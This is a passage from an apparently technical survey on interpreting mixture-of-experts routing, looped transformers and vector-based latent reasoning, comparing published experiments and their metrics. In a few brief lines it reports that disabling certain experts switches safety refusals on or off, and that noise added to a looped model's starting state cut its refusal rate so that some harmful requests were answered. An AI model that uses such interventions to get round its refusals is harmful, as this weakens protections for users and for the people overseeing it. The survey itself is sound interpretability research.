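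Some experts seem to be active in almost every subject area. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) calls these a "standing committee" and counts an expert as a member if it ranks among the chosen ones in more than 80% of subject areas, which means at least eight of the nine used there. A subject label would be meaningless for such an expert, though high activity does not show how much the expert contributes to any answer.

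### How both results can be right

The two groups tested their labels on different examples, which accounts for much of the gap between their scores.

| | Herbst and colleagues | Lasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Positive examples | 10 of the 40 snippets with the expert's largest contributions | 15 passages with at least one token that went to the expert |
| Negative examples | 10 snippets from other experts in the same layer | 85 random passages in which the expert never ran |
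| F1 for always answering "yes" | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Reported result | above 0.8 for most experts | 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, 0.60 on OLMoE |

The proportion of negative examples matters a great deal. Suppose a label lets the scorer recognise 90% of the true cases and wrongly accept 20% of the others. With ten of each, that makes 9 hits, 1 miss and 2 false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 9}{2 \times 9 + 2 + 1} \approx 0.86$$

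With 15 positive and 85 negative examples, the same label produces on average 13.5 hits, 1.5 misses and 17 false alarms. The score drops to about 0.59, even though the expert and the label are unchanged.

The score also depends on which positive examples are chosen. If an expert makes its largest contributions on C directives and smaller ones on herbs, the top 40 snippets may contain no herbs at all. The description "Runs on C directives" would then score perfectly on the first test but miss many cases in the second. Lasy and colleagues saw roughly this when they applied the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues under their own rules. It scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, where it scored lower than a plain list of the 100 tokens most common for each expert. For 19% of the OLMoE experts, the description was so narrow that it scored zero. Their scorer was also stricter about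 what counts as a match, and they say the absolute scores of the two papers are not comparable.

RouterInterp had advantages in this comparison because its explainer received examples for each of 45 features per expert, including cases where the feature was active but the expert did not run.

A mixed expert can also have clean neurons. An OLMoE expert has 1,024 neurons, so one could respond only to preprocessor directives and another only to spices, and the expert would still serve both. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) studied toy models in which experts that represent more features cleanly run less often on arbitrary inputs and much more often when their own features are present. Lasy and colleagues accept that the inside of an expert may be clean in this way, but their claim is about the router's decision to use the expert.

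A high labelling score therefore means that the expert's strongest contributions have something in common. Someone explaining a particular answer will mostly find ordinary contributions, so the second kind of test is the relevant one for them.

### Sequences of experts

Experts that each process a mix of topics can still be informative in combination. For example, a model might have two layers with two experts each. In the first layer, expert A processes code and cooking, and B processes law and medicine. In the second, C processes code and law, and D processes cooking and medicine. Every expert processes two topics, but only code goes through A and then C.

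Ye and colleagues argue that real models work like this. They recorded the top-ranked expert in each of layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b for about ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish, then grouped tokens whose top-ranked experts matched in all nine layers. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish "grasa" (fat) and the Chinese term for blood lipids. They report thousands of similarly coherent groups.

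In their best-known example, they traced 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some introduced a type in Python code, as in `a: int`, some introduced a list, and some separated hours from minutes. The three uses took visibly different paths although the token was the same. This evidence is visual rather than quantitative, and language models wrote the sample texts. The three kinds of colon also appear in very different contexts, so any part of the network that uses context should respond to them differently.

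The comparison between the two parts of the hidden state is better evidence. Ye and colleagues clustered tokens by the visible part, which the routers read, by the invisible part, and by the whole state, then grouped tokens that stayed together through the same nine layers. An automated check found at least 95% of the groups interpretable in all three cases, so coherence alone doesn't distinguish the visible part. But the groups based on the invisible part were mostly repetitions of one token, with 1.1 different tokens among ten examples, compared with 1.4 for the whole state and 4.3 for the visible part. The visible part does seem to bring together different words with a similar role.

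This still doesn't explain an answer. The paths include only the top-ranked expert in each layer, but gpt-oss-20b runs four. There are $32^9$ possible paths, about 35 trillion, so tokens that share one exactly are bound to have a lot in common. If foreign places or fatty foods share a path, a reader learns what kind of token went through, but not what the nine experts did with it. Ye and colleagues leave open whether changing the visible part would change the model's behaviour in a controlled way.

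### Removing, blocking and steering experts

An expert's label can correctly describe when the expert runs even if the expert is irrelevant to the output. Herbst and colleagues tried to rule this out for 30 OLMoE experts. They wrote test sentences to fit the labels, such as one in which an expert should help to complete "the elephant in the room", and calculated how much each expert contributed to the score of the expected word. The labelled expert was usually the top contributor or among the top eight in its layer. In 80% of cases, the router did not choose it for sentences written for other experts. They call this causal attribution, but they changed nothing in the model. Their calculation also includes only what an expert adds directly to the final score, not its effects on later layers.

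Researchers can intervene on an expert in several ways, which measure different effects. In the three-expert example, a researcher can set the output of expert 2 to zero, so that the layer adds only $0.38\,E_3(h)$. This shows what the output loses without expert 2. The researcher can instead block expert 2 before the router chooses. Experts 3 and 1 are then chosen, with scores of 1.5 and 1, and the layer adds $0.62\,E_3(h) + 0.38\,E_1(h)$. This shows how well the other experts can replace expert 2. Either change may also alter the choices of later routers.

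The most detailed interventions come from very small models. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, trained models with 76 to 84 million parameters on Wikipedia text. Each of the eight layers has 1,024 experts, and each expert only reads one direction of the hidden state and writes along one other. The router places tokens and experts in a shared 64-dimensional space and picks the experts whose directions are closest to the token's.

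Ternovtsii and Bilak's own inspection doesn't support their claim that these experts are "monosemantic by construction". They looked at the ten words that each expert promotes most. About 15% of the experts had a clear single topic, such as "before, after, prior, earlier" or a list of European capitals. Another 8% turned one kind of thing into another, such as verb stems into endings, and 12% absorbed very common tokens and debris. The remaining 65% were moderately mixed, so a single direction can evidently serve more than one meaning.

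The clear experts did affect the output. For the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", zeroing one expert in layer 6 cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. Rewriting the output direction of a geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 46% on relevant prompts and had no effect on control prompts. Blocking the main expert for time words lowered their probability by 34%, and also blocking up to 99 of its neighbours made no further difference. Blocking the expert for number words had no effect because the router rarely chose it on the test prompts.

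The control for the blocking test is weak, though. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but an expert picked at random from 1,024 would almost never have run on those prompts anyway. Blocking another expert that did run would have been a fairer comparison.

Steering produced the largest measured effects. Ternovtsii and Bilak shifted the token's position in the routing space towards the time expert, and the probability of time words rose by a median of 321% over 44 prompts. On prompts that were already about time, it rose from 0.17 to 0.49. The effect was much smaller for other topics, at 19% for legal words and 3% for social words. The shift changes the token's closeness to every expert in the layer, so the effect can't be attributed to one expert alone. Two shifts in the same layer interfered with each other, while the effects of shifts in different layers were nearly additive. An ordinary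 linear router allowed similar steering, but they first had to run prompts through the model to find the right experts.

This may not carry over to large models. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) describes a pre-registered test on Command A+, an open model from Cohere with 218 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, eight of which run. The experimenters fixed a map of expert families before masking experts to see whether the families mattered as the routing suggested. According to the paper's subtitle, the apparent modularity "mostly dissolves". The test covers only one model, but that model is more than two thousand times the size of those that Ternovtsii and Bilak used, and full-size experts have many more directions in which to mix features.

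Groups of experts in larger models do have some causal importance. Lasy and colleagues cite work in which a model kept most of its coding ability after researchers removed half of its experts, and other work in which switching off a small set of experts reliably turned safety refusals on or off. They point out that an expert can be necessary for refusals and also do many other things. This is quite a serious limit on explanations, because if the experts needed for refusals also run on recipes, seeing them run would be poor evidence that the model was about to refuse.

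### Models built to have readable experts

If ordinary training mixes unrelated features in one expert, developers could train experts to be easier to interpret. The simplest idea is to use more experts, so that each has less to cover. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) tested this in an image classifier by removing one expert's contribution and measuring which classes lost accuracy. With 32 experts, one processed images of alligators, limousines and a quilt. As the number of experts rose to 1,024, the loss was increasingly concentrated in single classes.

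*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) applies a similar approach to language models and also changes the router so that it favours experts with more interpretable activations. Lasy and colleagues object that this design needs more experts than is optimal for a given amount of training compute, and more than successful open models typically have. The more interpretable model is therefore worse for the same training budget, or needs a larger budget to be as good.

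*Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) gives each expert its own coordinates to write to, so the experts' contributions don't overlap as they do in an ordinary mixture, where all experts add to the same coordinates. On data with known hidden causes, both designs learned to route by cause about equally well, but removing one expert's slice affected fewer causes in the new design. With many experts, however, each gets few coordinates. If Kimi K3 divided its hidden state of 7,168 numbers among the 896 experts of a layer, each expert would have eight numbers to write to.

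Ternovtsii and Bilak's results give a rough idea of how much a readable router worsens a model's predictions. Their model with the geometric router had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 33.93, about 3.6% higher than the 32.76 of the model with an ordinary router. However, in a companion study with 15 training runs, they found five routing designs equivalent to within one point. The two models are also far too small to show how large the difference would be at the scale of a commercial system.

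Developers can also tell the router during training which task each example belongs to. Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, prove that a one-layer model can have exactly one expert per task. In their construction, the router uses the template of a sentence, such as "… is in …", to choose an expert, which then looks up the fact about Paris or Madrid. The expert for a task needs at most $L\,|T| + N$ neurons, where $|T|$ is the number of the task's templates, $L$ their maximum length and $N$ a limit on the number of facts. The proof does not show that training finds such weights. In experiments with synthetic data, training objectives that named the task matched experts to tasks much more clearly than standard objectives did, but these objectives require a list of tasks, which no one has for most text.

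## What skipped and repeated layers do

Expert routing varies which weights process a token, while other designs vary how many layers process it by skipping or repeating some. Experiments on looped models, which repeat layers, support treating a higher loop count as a sign of a harder token in some artificial tasks, but mostly not in ordinary text.

### Layers that a token can skip

Early exit is the oldest of these designs. Because each layer only adds to the hidden state, a model can stop after a middle layer and decode the vector it has at that point. It only needs a rule for when to stop, and *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) describes two kinds. Adaptive Computation Time (2016) and PonderNet (2021) trained a network to estimate at each step whether to stop. Later transformers with early exit stopped once the prediction was confident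 enough or had stopped changing.

Mixture-of-depths, which Raposo and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets tokens skip layers in the middle of the network. At each such layer, a router scores the tokens and sends a fixed number of them through, while the others bypass the layer unchanged. A token may skip a layer only because other tokens scored higher, so a record of skipped layers doesn't show how much processing the token needed.

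### Huginn and Ouro

A looped model usually has three parts. Opening layers turn the text into vectors, a shared block processes them $r$ times, and closing layers turn the result into a prediction. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn this way, with 3.5 billion parameters, two opening layers, four layers in the block and two closing layers. For an input $x$ it computes

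$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

where $P$, $R$ and $C$ are the three parts and the starting state $s_0$ consists of random numbers. The block receives $e$ again on every loop, so it always has access to the prompt. Training used a random number of loops, 32 on average, and the closing layers therefore learned to work with states from short runs as well as long ones.

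Geiping and colleagues decode a prediction from Huginn after each loop and stop once it barely differs from the previous one, so no trained component has to decide when to stop. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions. A token that stops early has no states for the deeper loops, so later tokens read its deepest available state instead. Its stopping point can therefore affect the computation for every later token.

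*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Ouro, a looped language model with versions of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. Ouro has no separate opening or closing layers and loops its whole stack up to four times. The token vectors enter only once, as the starting state, so later loops can use only the information about the prompt that earlier loops preserved.

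Ouro also has a trained halting rule. After loop $t$, a small function called the exit gate gives a probability $\lambda_t$ of stopping there if the model has not stopped before. The model stops at the first loop where the accumulated probability reaches a threshold $q$:

$$1 - \prod_{j=1}^{t}(1 - \lambda_j) \ge q$$

If the gate's first three outputs are 10%, 40% and 60%, the accumulated probabilities are 10%, 46% and 78%. The model stops after the third loop if the operator sets the threshold at 50%, but runs a fourth if the threshold is 80%.

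Zhu and colleagues train the gate in two stages, first together with the model and then alone, with the model frozen. In the second stage the gate learns to predict whether a further loop is worthwhile. If the loop lowers the prediction error by $I$, the target probability of continuing is

$$w = \sigma\big(50\,(I - 0.005)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An improvement of 0.05 gives a target of 0.90. But if the loop brings no improvement at all, the target is still 0.44, so the gate never learns to be sure that it should stop. A gate that reproduced this target at every loop would accumulate 56%, 81% and 92%. With a threshold of 90% it would run three loops on a token that needed one.

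### What the number of loops shows

A simpler halting rule looks only at how much the hidden state still moves:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\lVert h_t - h_{t-1} \rVert}{\lVert h_{t-1} \rVert}$$

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, count a token as converged once this relative change falls below 2% and stays there. If the change is 40% on the first loop and halves each time, it goes to 20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5% and then 1.25%, crossing the threshold on the sixth loop. If the halving continued, all further loops together would move the state by only about another 1.25%, so it is reasonable to stop.

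The state has settled, but we can infer little about the problem from the six loops it took. A token whose first change is 80% needs seven loops if its changes shrink at the same rate. A token whose change starts at 40% and shrinks by only 30% on each loop needs ten. Neither has to be harder than the original token, and any of the three states can settle on a wrong answer.

*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) describes Attractor Models, in which the starting point matters a great deal. An ordinary transformer produces a first guess, and a smaller network refines it until it converges. As training progressed, the first guesses moved closer to the end points and the refinement took fewer steps, even though the texts had not become easier.

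Some movement of the hidden state has no bearing on the answer. Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, studied a looped model with 30 million parameters that had learned 2,000 synthetic facts. He first took a slowing of the hidden state as a sign that the answer was settled, but withdrew this interpretation when his controls contradicted it. Once the answer had appeared, about 96% of the state's movement (measured in squared length) only changed the vector's length. The model rescales the vector before it predicts a token, so these changes had practically no effect on the output. A rule based on $\rho_t$ would have counted this movement as unfinished computation. The study is a single-author preprint on a very small model, but other models that rescale the state before the output could have the same problem.

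For tasks with a known number of steps, harder problems take more loops. Popescu and colleagues trained small looped models on MANO, a set of arithmetic expressions modulo 23 with up to ten operations. Predictions for longer expressions stayed uncertain for more loops, and trained gates made a late exit more likely for them. Questions for Lam-Muir's model required chaining one to ten facts. As the chains got longer, the median loop at which the answer first ranked top rose from the first to the fourth.

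The pattern is much weaker in ordinary text. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight models from four families on several kinds of prompts, including mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty. Between the easiest and hardest levels, the number of times the top prediction changed during the loops differed by less than 0.08 per token, and the share of tokens that settled differed by less than three percentage points. The one exception was Huginn on plain arithmetic, where changes rose from 1.3 to 1.7 per token as the numbers grew from one digit to three.

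These findings are probably compatible. In MANO, the model must finish the whole calculation before it outputs a single token, so a longer expression means more work at that token. A model that writes out its answer to a hard mathematics problem can spread the work over hundreds of tokens, most of which are ordinary words.

A difference in the number of loops is hard to interpret. On questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam subjects, Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn, using its halting rule, ran on average 3.5 more loops for moral scenarios than for high school mathematics. The moral questions may have been harder for the model, or its predictions may have settled more slowly because several wordings were equally good.

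Different stopping rules also give different loop counts for the same computation. Popescu and colleagues compared Ouro's gate with simple rules based on the model's confidence or the movement of its hidden state. On HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion, the smaller Ouro averaged 3.94 loops and 72.8% accuracy with its gate, and 3.13 loops and 72.9% accuracy with a movement rule. Over twelve combinations of model and benchmark, the best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five, used fewer loops in seven, and did both in three. Many of the differences were small, and each came from a single run.

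The threshold can reverse a comparison between benchmarks. With the gate, the smaller Ouro averaged 2.72 loops on the easy part of the science test ARC and 2.65 on the hard part, although it answered 83% of the easy questions correctly and only 60% of the hard ones. In a separate speed test, it averaged 2.53 loops on the easy part and 2.65 on the hard part. Popescu and colleagues chose the threshold separately for each benchmark, so neither result shows which questions needed more computation.

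Popescu and colleagues' experiments on MANO show why a trained gate can do worse than a simple rule. The usual training method uses the gate's exit probabilities both to decide when to stop and to weight the error at each loop, so the gate shapes the states it later evaluates. They separated these roles by giving each loop a fixed weight in training and adding a stopping rule afterwards. With the better of their two main weightings and a rule based on the gap between the top two predictions, the models reached 95% accuracy with 1.38 loops on average and 99% with 1.55. Models with gates trained to match the same weighting needed 2.80 or 3.58 loops for 95%, depending on the type of gate, and did not reach 98%. With the other weighting, one type of gate reached 98% but needed 4.49 loops, compared with 2.66 for the simple rule.

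The gates themselves were capable enough, since a new gate stopped early and accurately when Popescu and colleagues fitted it to a frozen model that had been trained with fixed weights. Fitting a new gate to a frozen model that had been trained with a gate brought no improvement. A gate is therefore not an independent measure of the computation it is used to explain, because training with it may have changed how the states developed.

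Trained gates also seem to stop late. Olszowiec and colleagues recorded the loop after which each token's top prediction stopped changing. In six of the eight models, including all four versions of Ouro, 76–89% of the answer tokens were already final after the first loop. Ouro's gate signaled a stop 3.2 to 4.1 loops later. The gate of LoopUS, an ordinary model converted into a looped one, signaled a stop 16.6 loops later.

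Many tokens in any text are easy to predict, which makes the early figures less surprising, and the average doesn't show when the decisive digits became final. In the four versions of Ouro and two of the other models, 73–88% of the total change in the probabilities came in loops after the top token was final, and it mostly widened that token's lead. A count of four loops in the log of an Ouro run may therefore mainly reflect how conservative the gate is about stopping.

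### Looking for reasoning steps inside the loops

The loops contribute to Huginn's performance on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Huginn solved none of the problems with a single loop, and about 35% with its full number of loops and written reasoning. Geiping and colleagues hoped that looping would let a model reason in vectors without writing anything. If it does, the loops might correspond to steps in the reasoning, with one loop doing a calculation and the next using the result.

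In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such steps in Huginn. They gave it arithmetic questions with three one-digit numbers, such as $2 \times 3 + 1$, and used instructions and four examples to make it answer without written reasoning. If the model worked in steps, the intermediate result 6 should rise in the ranking of predicted tokens first, and the final result 7 should rise some loops later.

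Lu and colleagues did not find this order. They examined 67 questions that the model answered correctly, where the intermediate and final results were different single digits. Both numbers climbed quickly in the first few loops, and the final result was generally ahead. In most examples the two changed places around the sixth loop, which might mean that the model re-evaluated the answer using the intermediate result. The researchers left that question for later work.

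More loops also did not replace written reasoning in Huginn. Without written reasoning, its accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 3.1% with four loops to 4.9% with 32, then levelled off. Written reasoning raised it to 24.9% under the same strict scoring.

This is weak evidence that Huginn lacks internal steps. The model answered just 19% of the arithmetic questions correctly, so it may be a poor model for studying orderly reasoning. The test would also miss the 6 if the model stored and used it in some form other than a candidate for the next word. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the steps may be too subtle or distributed for their tools to detect, and suggest activation patching as a next test.

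Lam-Muir's model shows that this can happen, at least on a small scale. It correctly answered 334 of 340 new questions, many of which required long chains of facts. Yet the intermediate facts never met his criterion for appearing in the vocabulary projection, at any loop or chain length. The model must have combined the facts, because the answer depends on them. It also reached the end of ten-fact chains in about four loops, so it cannot have used one loop for each fact.

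Lam-Muir notes that another looped model, DiscoLoop, had readable intermediate results on two-step questions. Whether such results are readable seems to depend on how developers train the model. A model may still have computed them even if they don't appear in the vocabulary projection.

Huang and colleagues' results suggest that a looped model's intermediate states may matter less than its final state. They trained a second network to produce the final state directly while the model read the prompt, but the model still used its loops to write the answer. Reading long prompts became up to 1.79 times faster, and the average benchmark score fell by 1.0 to 4.5 points. The second network could have learned a shorter version of the same steps, so the results don't prove that it used no intermediate steps. Still, a detailed account of every loop may describe work the model could have done another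 way.

### When vocabulary projection fails

Lu and colleagues also found that their main method, decoding Huginn's states, was unreliable. They decoded each state in two ways, by projecting it directly onto the vocabulary and by passing it through the two closing layers first. The two approaches gave contradictory results, depending on which of the block's four layers had produced the state.

| Layer in the block | Vocabulary projection | Decoding through the closing layers |
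|---|---|---|
| First | mostly numbers, such as "5" and "3" | general words, such as "answer" and "clarification" |
| Fourth | unrelated words, such as "unity" and "friendships" | numbers, such as "6" and "5" |

The architecture explains much of this. Only the fourth layer passes its output to the closing layers, which translate it before the output step. Vocabulary projection skips this translation, so it applies the output step to a vector in the wrong format. The first layer's output has the opposite problem, because the closing layers never receive it in normal use. Lu and colleagues add that the fourth layer's output may differ from the others because it has to serve both the closing layers and the next loop.

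In a plot of the answer's rank against depth, the mismatch produces a spike at the same layer on every loop. A researcher who didn't know the architecture might think the model repeatedly found and lost the answer.

The problem largely disappears in Ouro for states at the end of a loop. Training computes a prediction after every loop with the same output step, so these states are in the right format for that step. Olszowiec and colleagues use this property in all eight models by reading each state only at the end of the block and through the model's own output path, which in Huginn includes the closing layers.

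The Jacobian lens, a more elaborate method, translates a state by estimating how small changes to it would affect later outputs. According to Olszowiec and colleagues, Wang and Reid (2026) found that this lens fails at Ouro's loop boundaries and works over only about two loops in Huginn.

A correctly decoded prediction can still mislead, because it shows only what the model would output if it stopped at that point. Olszowiec and colleagues measured how well each loop predicted the next token of the prompt, where the right answer is known. For 3–11% of the tokens, an earlier loop had the right prediction and the last loop did not. Some of these earlier predictions may have been right by luck, since a prediction that changes several times has several chances to be right, and taking a majority vote over the loops never beat the best single loop. These cases therefore don't establish that the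 model had computed the right answer and then discarded it.

More loops can also make predictions worse. The two versions of Ouro trained further on written reasoning predicted the prompt best after one or two loops on most of the datasets. In the smaller one, the later loops corrected the predictions for 7.0% of the tokens and spoiled them for 9.1%. The standard versions were best after three or four loops and got worse when Olszowiec and colleagues ran them for six, two more than in training. These results measure how well the models predict a prompt, so they don't show that the models would solve problems better with fewer loops.

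Zhu and colleagues argue that Ouro's intermediate states agree with its final outputs better than written reasoning does, and take this as a sign of greater causal faithfulness. Agreement alone doesn't establish this, because if most tokens are final after the first loop, later loops will agree with the output whether or not they helped choose it. Olszowiec and colleagues cite Luo and Yu (2026), who found that in both Huginn and Ouro, a loop's agreement with the final answer is separate from its correctness.

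### The same weights at different loops

Shared weights could make a looped model easier to analyse than an ordinary one. If every loop does the same thing, a description of one loop covers them all. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found something close to this in three of four models. A loop of two layers that work on single numbers is enough to show the effect. The first layer halves the number it receives and adds the prompt, which is 6, and the second layer halves the result:

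$$a_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,b_{t-1} + 6, \qquad b_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_t$$

Starting from $b_0 = 0$, the first layer outputs 6, 7.5 and 7.88 on successive loops, approaching 8, while the second outputs 3, 3.75 and 3.94, approaching 4. Each layer has its own fixed point, and the hidden state keeps alternating between 8 and 4. Blayney and colleagues call this a cyclic fixed point.

To look for such cycles, they ran the models on 256 GSM8K problems and compared each layer's output with its output on the 128th loop. Huginn, a small model called Parcae and a Llama model converted into a looped one quickly came close to their final states, while the smaller Ouro kept drifting. The attention patterns also stabilised. Within each loop, most of the models went through roughly the same sequence of stages that a comparable ordinary model goes through once across all its layers. The exception was Huginn, whose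 sequence did not resemble that of any known ordinary model.

Olszowiec and colleagues found a similar regularity in the attention heads. They used eight statistics to describe where each head in the block's last layer attends, and measured how much these changed between loops relative to how much they differed between heads. On this scale, 0 means a fixed role and 1 means no recognisable role. The models scored from 0.02 to 0.44. Existing labels for heads, such as "attends to the previous token", may therefore carry over to looped models.

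But a head with a stable general role can still behave differently on different loops. The smaller Ouro has the highest value, 0.44, yet the same study shows such a change in that model. When prompts stated the answer to a question before asking it, the block's last layer gave the stated answer no special attention on the first loop. By the third loop, its attention to the answer had risen sixteenfold, to about twice the level expected if attention were spread evenly. A sparse autoencoder or probe trained on first-loop states from that layer could easily miss what happens on the third.

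The cycle is most regular once the state has settled, but the model has often chosen the token before then. In Huginn, a third of the answer tokens were final after the first loop, and 90% were final after eight to eleven loops. A researcher who analyses one typical late loop therefore gets a clear description of a stage when most tokens are already final.

Whether a model settles seems to depend largely on whether it receives the prompt again at each loop. In the two-layer example, the second layer's output approaches 4 whatever the starting number. From $b_0 = 100$, it produces 28, 10, 5.5 and 4.4. If the prompt entered only as the starting number, with no 6 added later, the output would shrink towards zero for every prompt, and the information in the prompt would be lost. A loop that doesn't receive the prompt again can preserve it only if different starting states lead to different outcomes.

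Blayney and colleagues tested this in untrained twelve-layer models. Most variants settled when the prompt was supplied at every loop, but none did otherwise. Ouro's arrangement of rescaling steps was unstable in both cases, so the missing prompt may be only part of the reason Ouro drifts. Size also matters, as Olszowiec and colleagues found that 93–96% of tokens settled in the larger Ouro and 10–19% in the smaller one, though they used a looser criterion and only six loops.

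The difference between the two designs is largest when researchers disturb the starting state. Olszowiec and colleagues added random noise to it at the last position of the prompt. Models that receive the prompt again kept their usual rates of refusals and broken text even when the noise was fifty times as large as the state. In the other models, noise four times as large as the state turned the answers into broken text or fluent text about something else. With noise twice as large as the state, the smaller Ouro still wrote fluently but refused only 25% of the safety test requests instead of 73%. Of the 73 answers that changed, only 12 followed the harmful request. Many of the others answered a misread version of it or began to reason and never reached an answer.

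This difference also affects activation patching. Suppose researchers replace Huginn's hidden state on an early loop with the state from another prompt, and the answer does not change. In an ordinary model, that would suggest that the replaced state carried nothing important or that other components compensated. In Huginn, the later loops may have rebuilt the original state from the original prompt, as the two-layer example does when it starts at 100. To test what the prompt contributes, researchers would have to replace the output of the opening layers, which enters the block on every loop.

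## Reasoning steps kept as vectors instead of text

A looped model does its extra computation inside a single token. Coconut and CODI, two widely studied latent reasoning methods, spread it over several positions, like a written chain of thought, but each position holds a vector instead of a token. In small models trained on arithmetic, researchers can decode most of the steps behind correct answers. On the logic puzzles that first made the approach look promising, the models hardly used the vectors, so there was little latent reasoning to explain.

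### How Coconut and CODI work

When an ordinary model turns its last hidden state into a token, it discards a lot of detail. A choice among the roughly 50,000 tokens of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, carries at most 16 bits, while the hidden state behind it has 768 numbers. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, skip the conversion. In their method, Coconut, a marker after the question switches the model to latent mode, and the next input is then

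$$x_{t+1} = h_t \quad \text{instead of} \quad x_{t+1} = e(\text{token}_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the last hidden state at position $t$ and $e$ looks up a token's vector. After a fixed number of vectors, six in most of the experiments, a second marker switches the model back to text and it writes the answer. Every question in a dataset gets the same number of vectors, so the input doesn't decide how much computation it receives.

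Hao and colleagues train GPT-2 to reason with vectors by starting with written solutions and replacing the steps in stages. Suppose Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The written solution is $10 \times 3 = 30$, $5 \times 8 = 40$ and $30 + 40 = 70$. The model first learns to write all three steps. Then two vectors replace the first step, four replace the first two, and six replace all three. Training scores only the remaining text, so the vectors have to help predict that text but need not encode the steps they replace. The trained model solved 34.1% of GSM8K problems, compared with 42.9% for GPT-2 with written reasoning and 16.5% for a model that always answered at once. When the vector model was trained on questions and answers alone, it solved 14.4%.

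Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, avoid the stages by training one model on two tasks at once. As the teacher, it learns to write out the solution and the answer. As the student, it produces six vectors and then the answer. A third term in the training objective pulls the two together at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:":

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{student}} + \gamma\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{\ell=1}^{M} \left| h^{\ell}_{\text{teacher}} - h^{\ell}_{\text{student}} \right|$$

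Here $M$ is the number of layers, and the last term adjusts only the student's states. The teacher's state at the colon is meant to reflect the whole written solution, so a student that reaches the same state should have done equivalent work. The teacher's text leaves out the last step, because the teacher could otherwise copy the final number from it. Including that step lowered GPT-2's accuracy from 43.7% to 31.7%. CODI also passes each vector through a small extra network before feeding it back in.

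CODI's 43.7% nearly matches the 44.1% that GPT-2 reached with written reasoning in the same experiments, and CODI was about 2.7 times as fast. On a Llama model with about a billion parameters, CODI solved 55.6%, compared with 61.6% for written reasoning.

### Whether the models need the vectors

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, used both methods to train GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B on three datasets, with six vectors per question. GSM8k-Aug is an enlarged version of GSM8K whose solutions contain only equations. PrOntoQA and ProsQA are logic puzzles about invented categories. For example, the model is told, among dozens of irrelevant facts, that Tom is a bompus, every bompus is a wumpus and every wumpus is a zhorpus. It has to work out that Tom is a zhorpus.

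They first cut the reasoning short by inserting the end marker after zero to five vectors, and noted the point where the model's answer stopped changing. For comparison, they removed whole steps from models that reason in writing. The table gives the average share of the reasoning that each model needed.

| Dataset and base model | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k-Aug, GPT-2 | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
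| GSM8k-Aug, Llama | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |
| ProsQA, GPT-2 | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| ProsQA, Llama | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| PrOntoQA, GPT-2 | 47.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| PrOntoQA, Llama | 54.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

On the logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer without any vectors. They might still have used the vectors when they were available, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also replaced each vector with its average over many questions, which erases whatever is specific to the question. This changed accuracy on the two logic datasets by at most 0.2 percentage points, but lowered it on arithmetic by 5.8 to 31.5 points.

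On ProsQA, though, Coconut with GPT-2 got 98.0% right, compared with 76.0% for a model that answered immediately and 74.2% for one that reasoned in writing. Much of the gap comes from the training data, because a Coconut model is trained on written solutions and the model that answers immediately is not. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained models that could answer in all three ways, so that every mode benefited from the same data. Immediate answers on ProsQA then rose to 94.2%, the same score as with vectors. On both logic datasets, the scores for vectors and immediate answers differed by at most 0.4 points.

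Hao and colleagues' own results had already suggested this. When they kept the staged training but left out the vectors, GPT-2 still reached 95.5% on ProsQA, compared with 97.0% for full Coconut. PrOntoQA may not require logic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that every problem in it can be solved by moving, at each step, to the category that, according to the question, belongs to the most other categories. This is also the category that appears most often in the question.

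Latent reasoning also helped the three-way models little on arithmetic. Using the vectors changed accuracy by between −2.4 and +5.9 points compared with answering at once, while written reasoning beat the vectors by 3.5 to 29.3 points. This small effect seems to conflict with the damage that average vectors did, but the models in those experiments had never trained on immediate answers. A model that is also trained on them may learn to do more of the arithmetic while it reads the question.

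An explanation based on decoded vectors is therefore useful only when the answer depends on those vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe sensibly restricted the rest of their analysis to the models trained on arithmetic.

### Reading the steps

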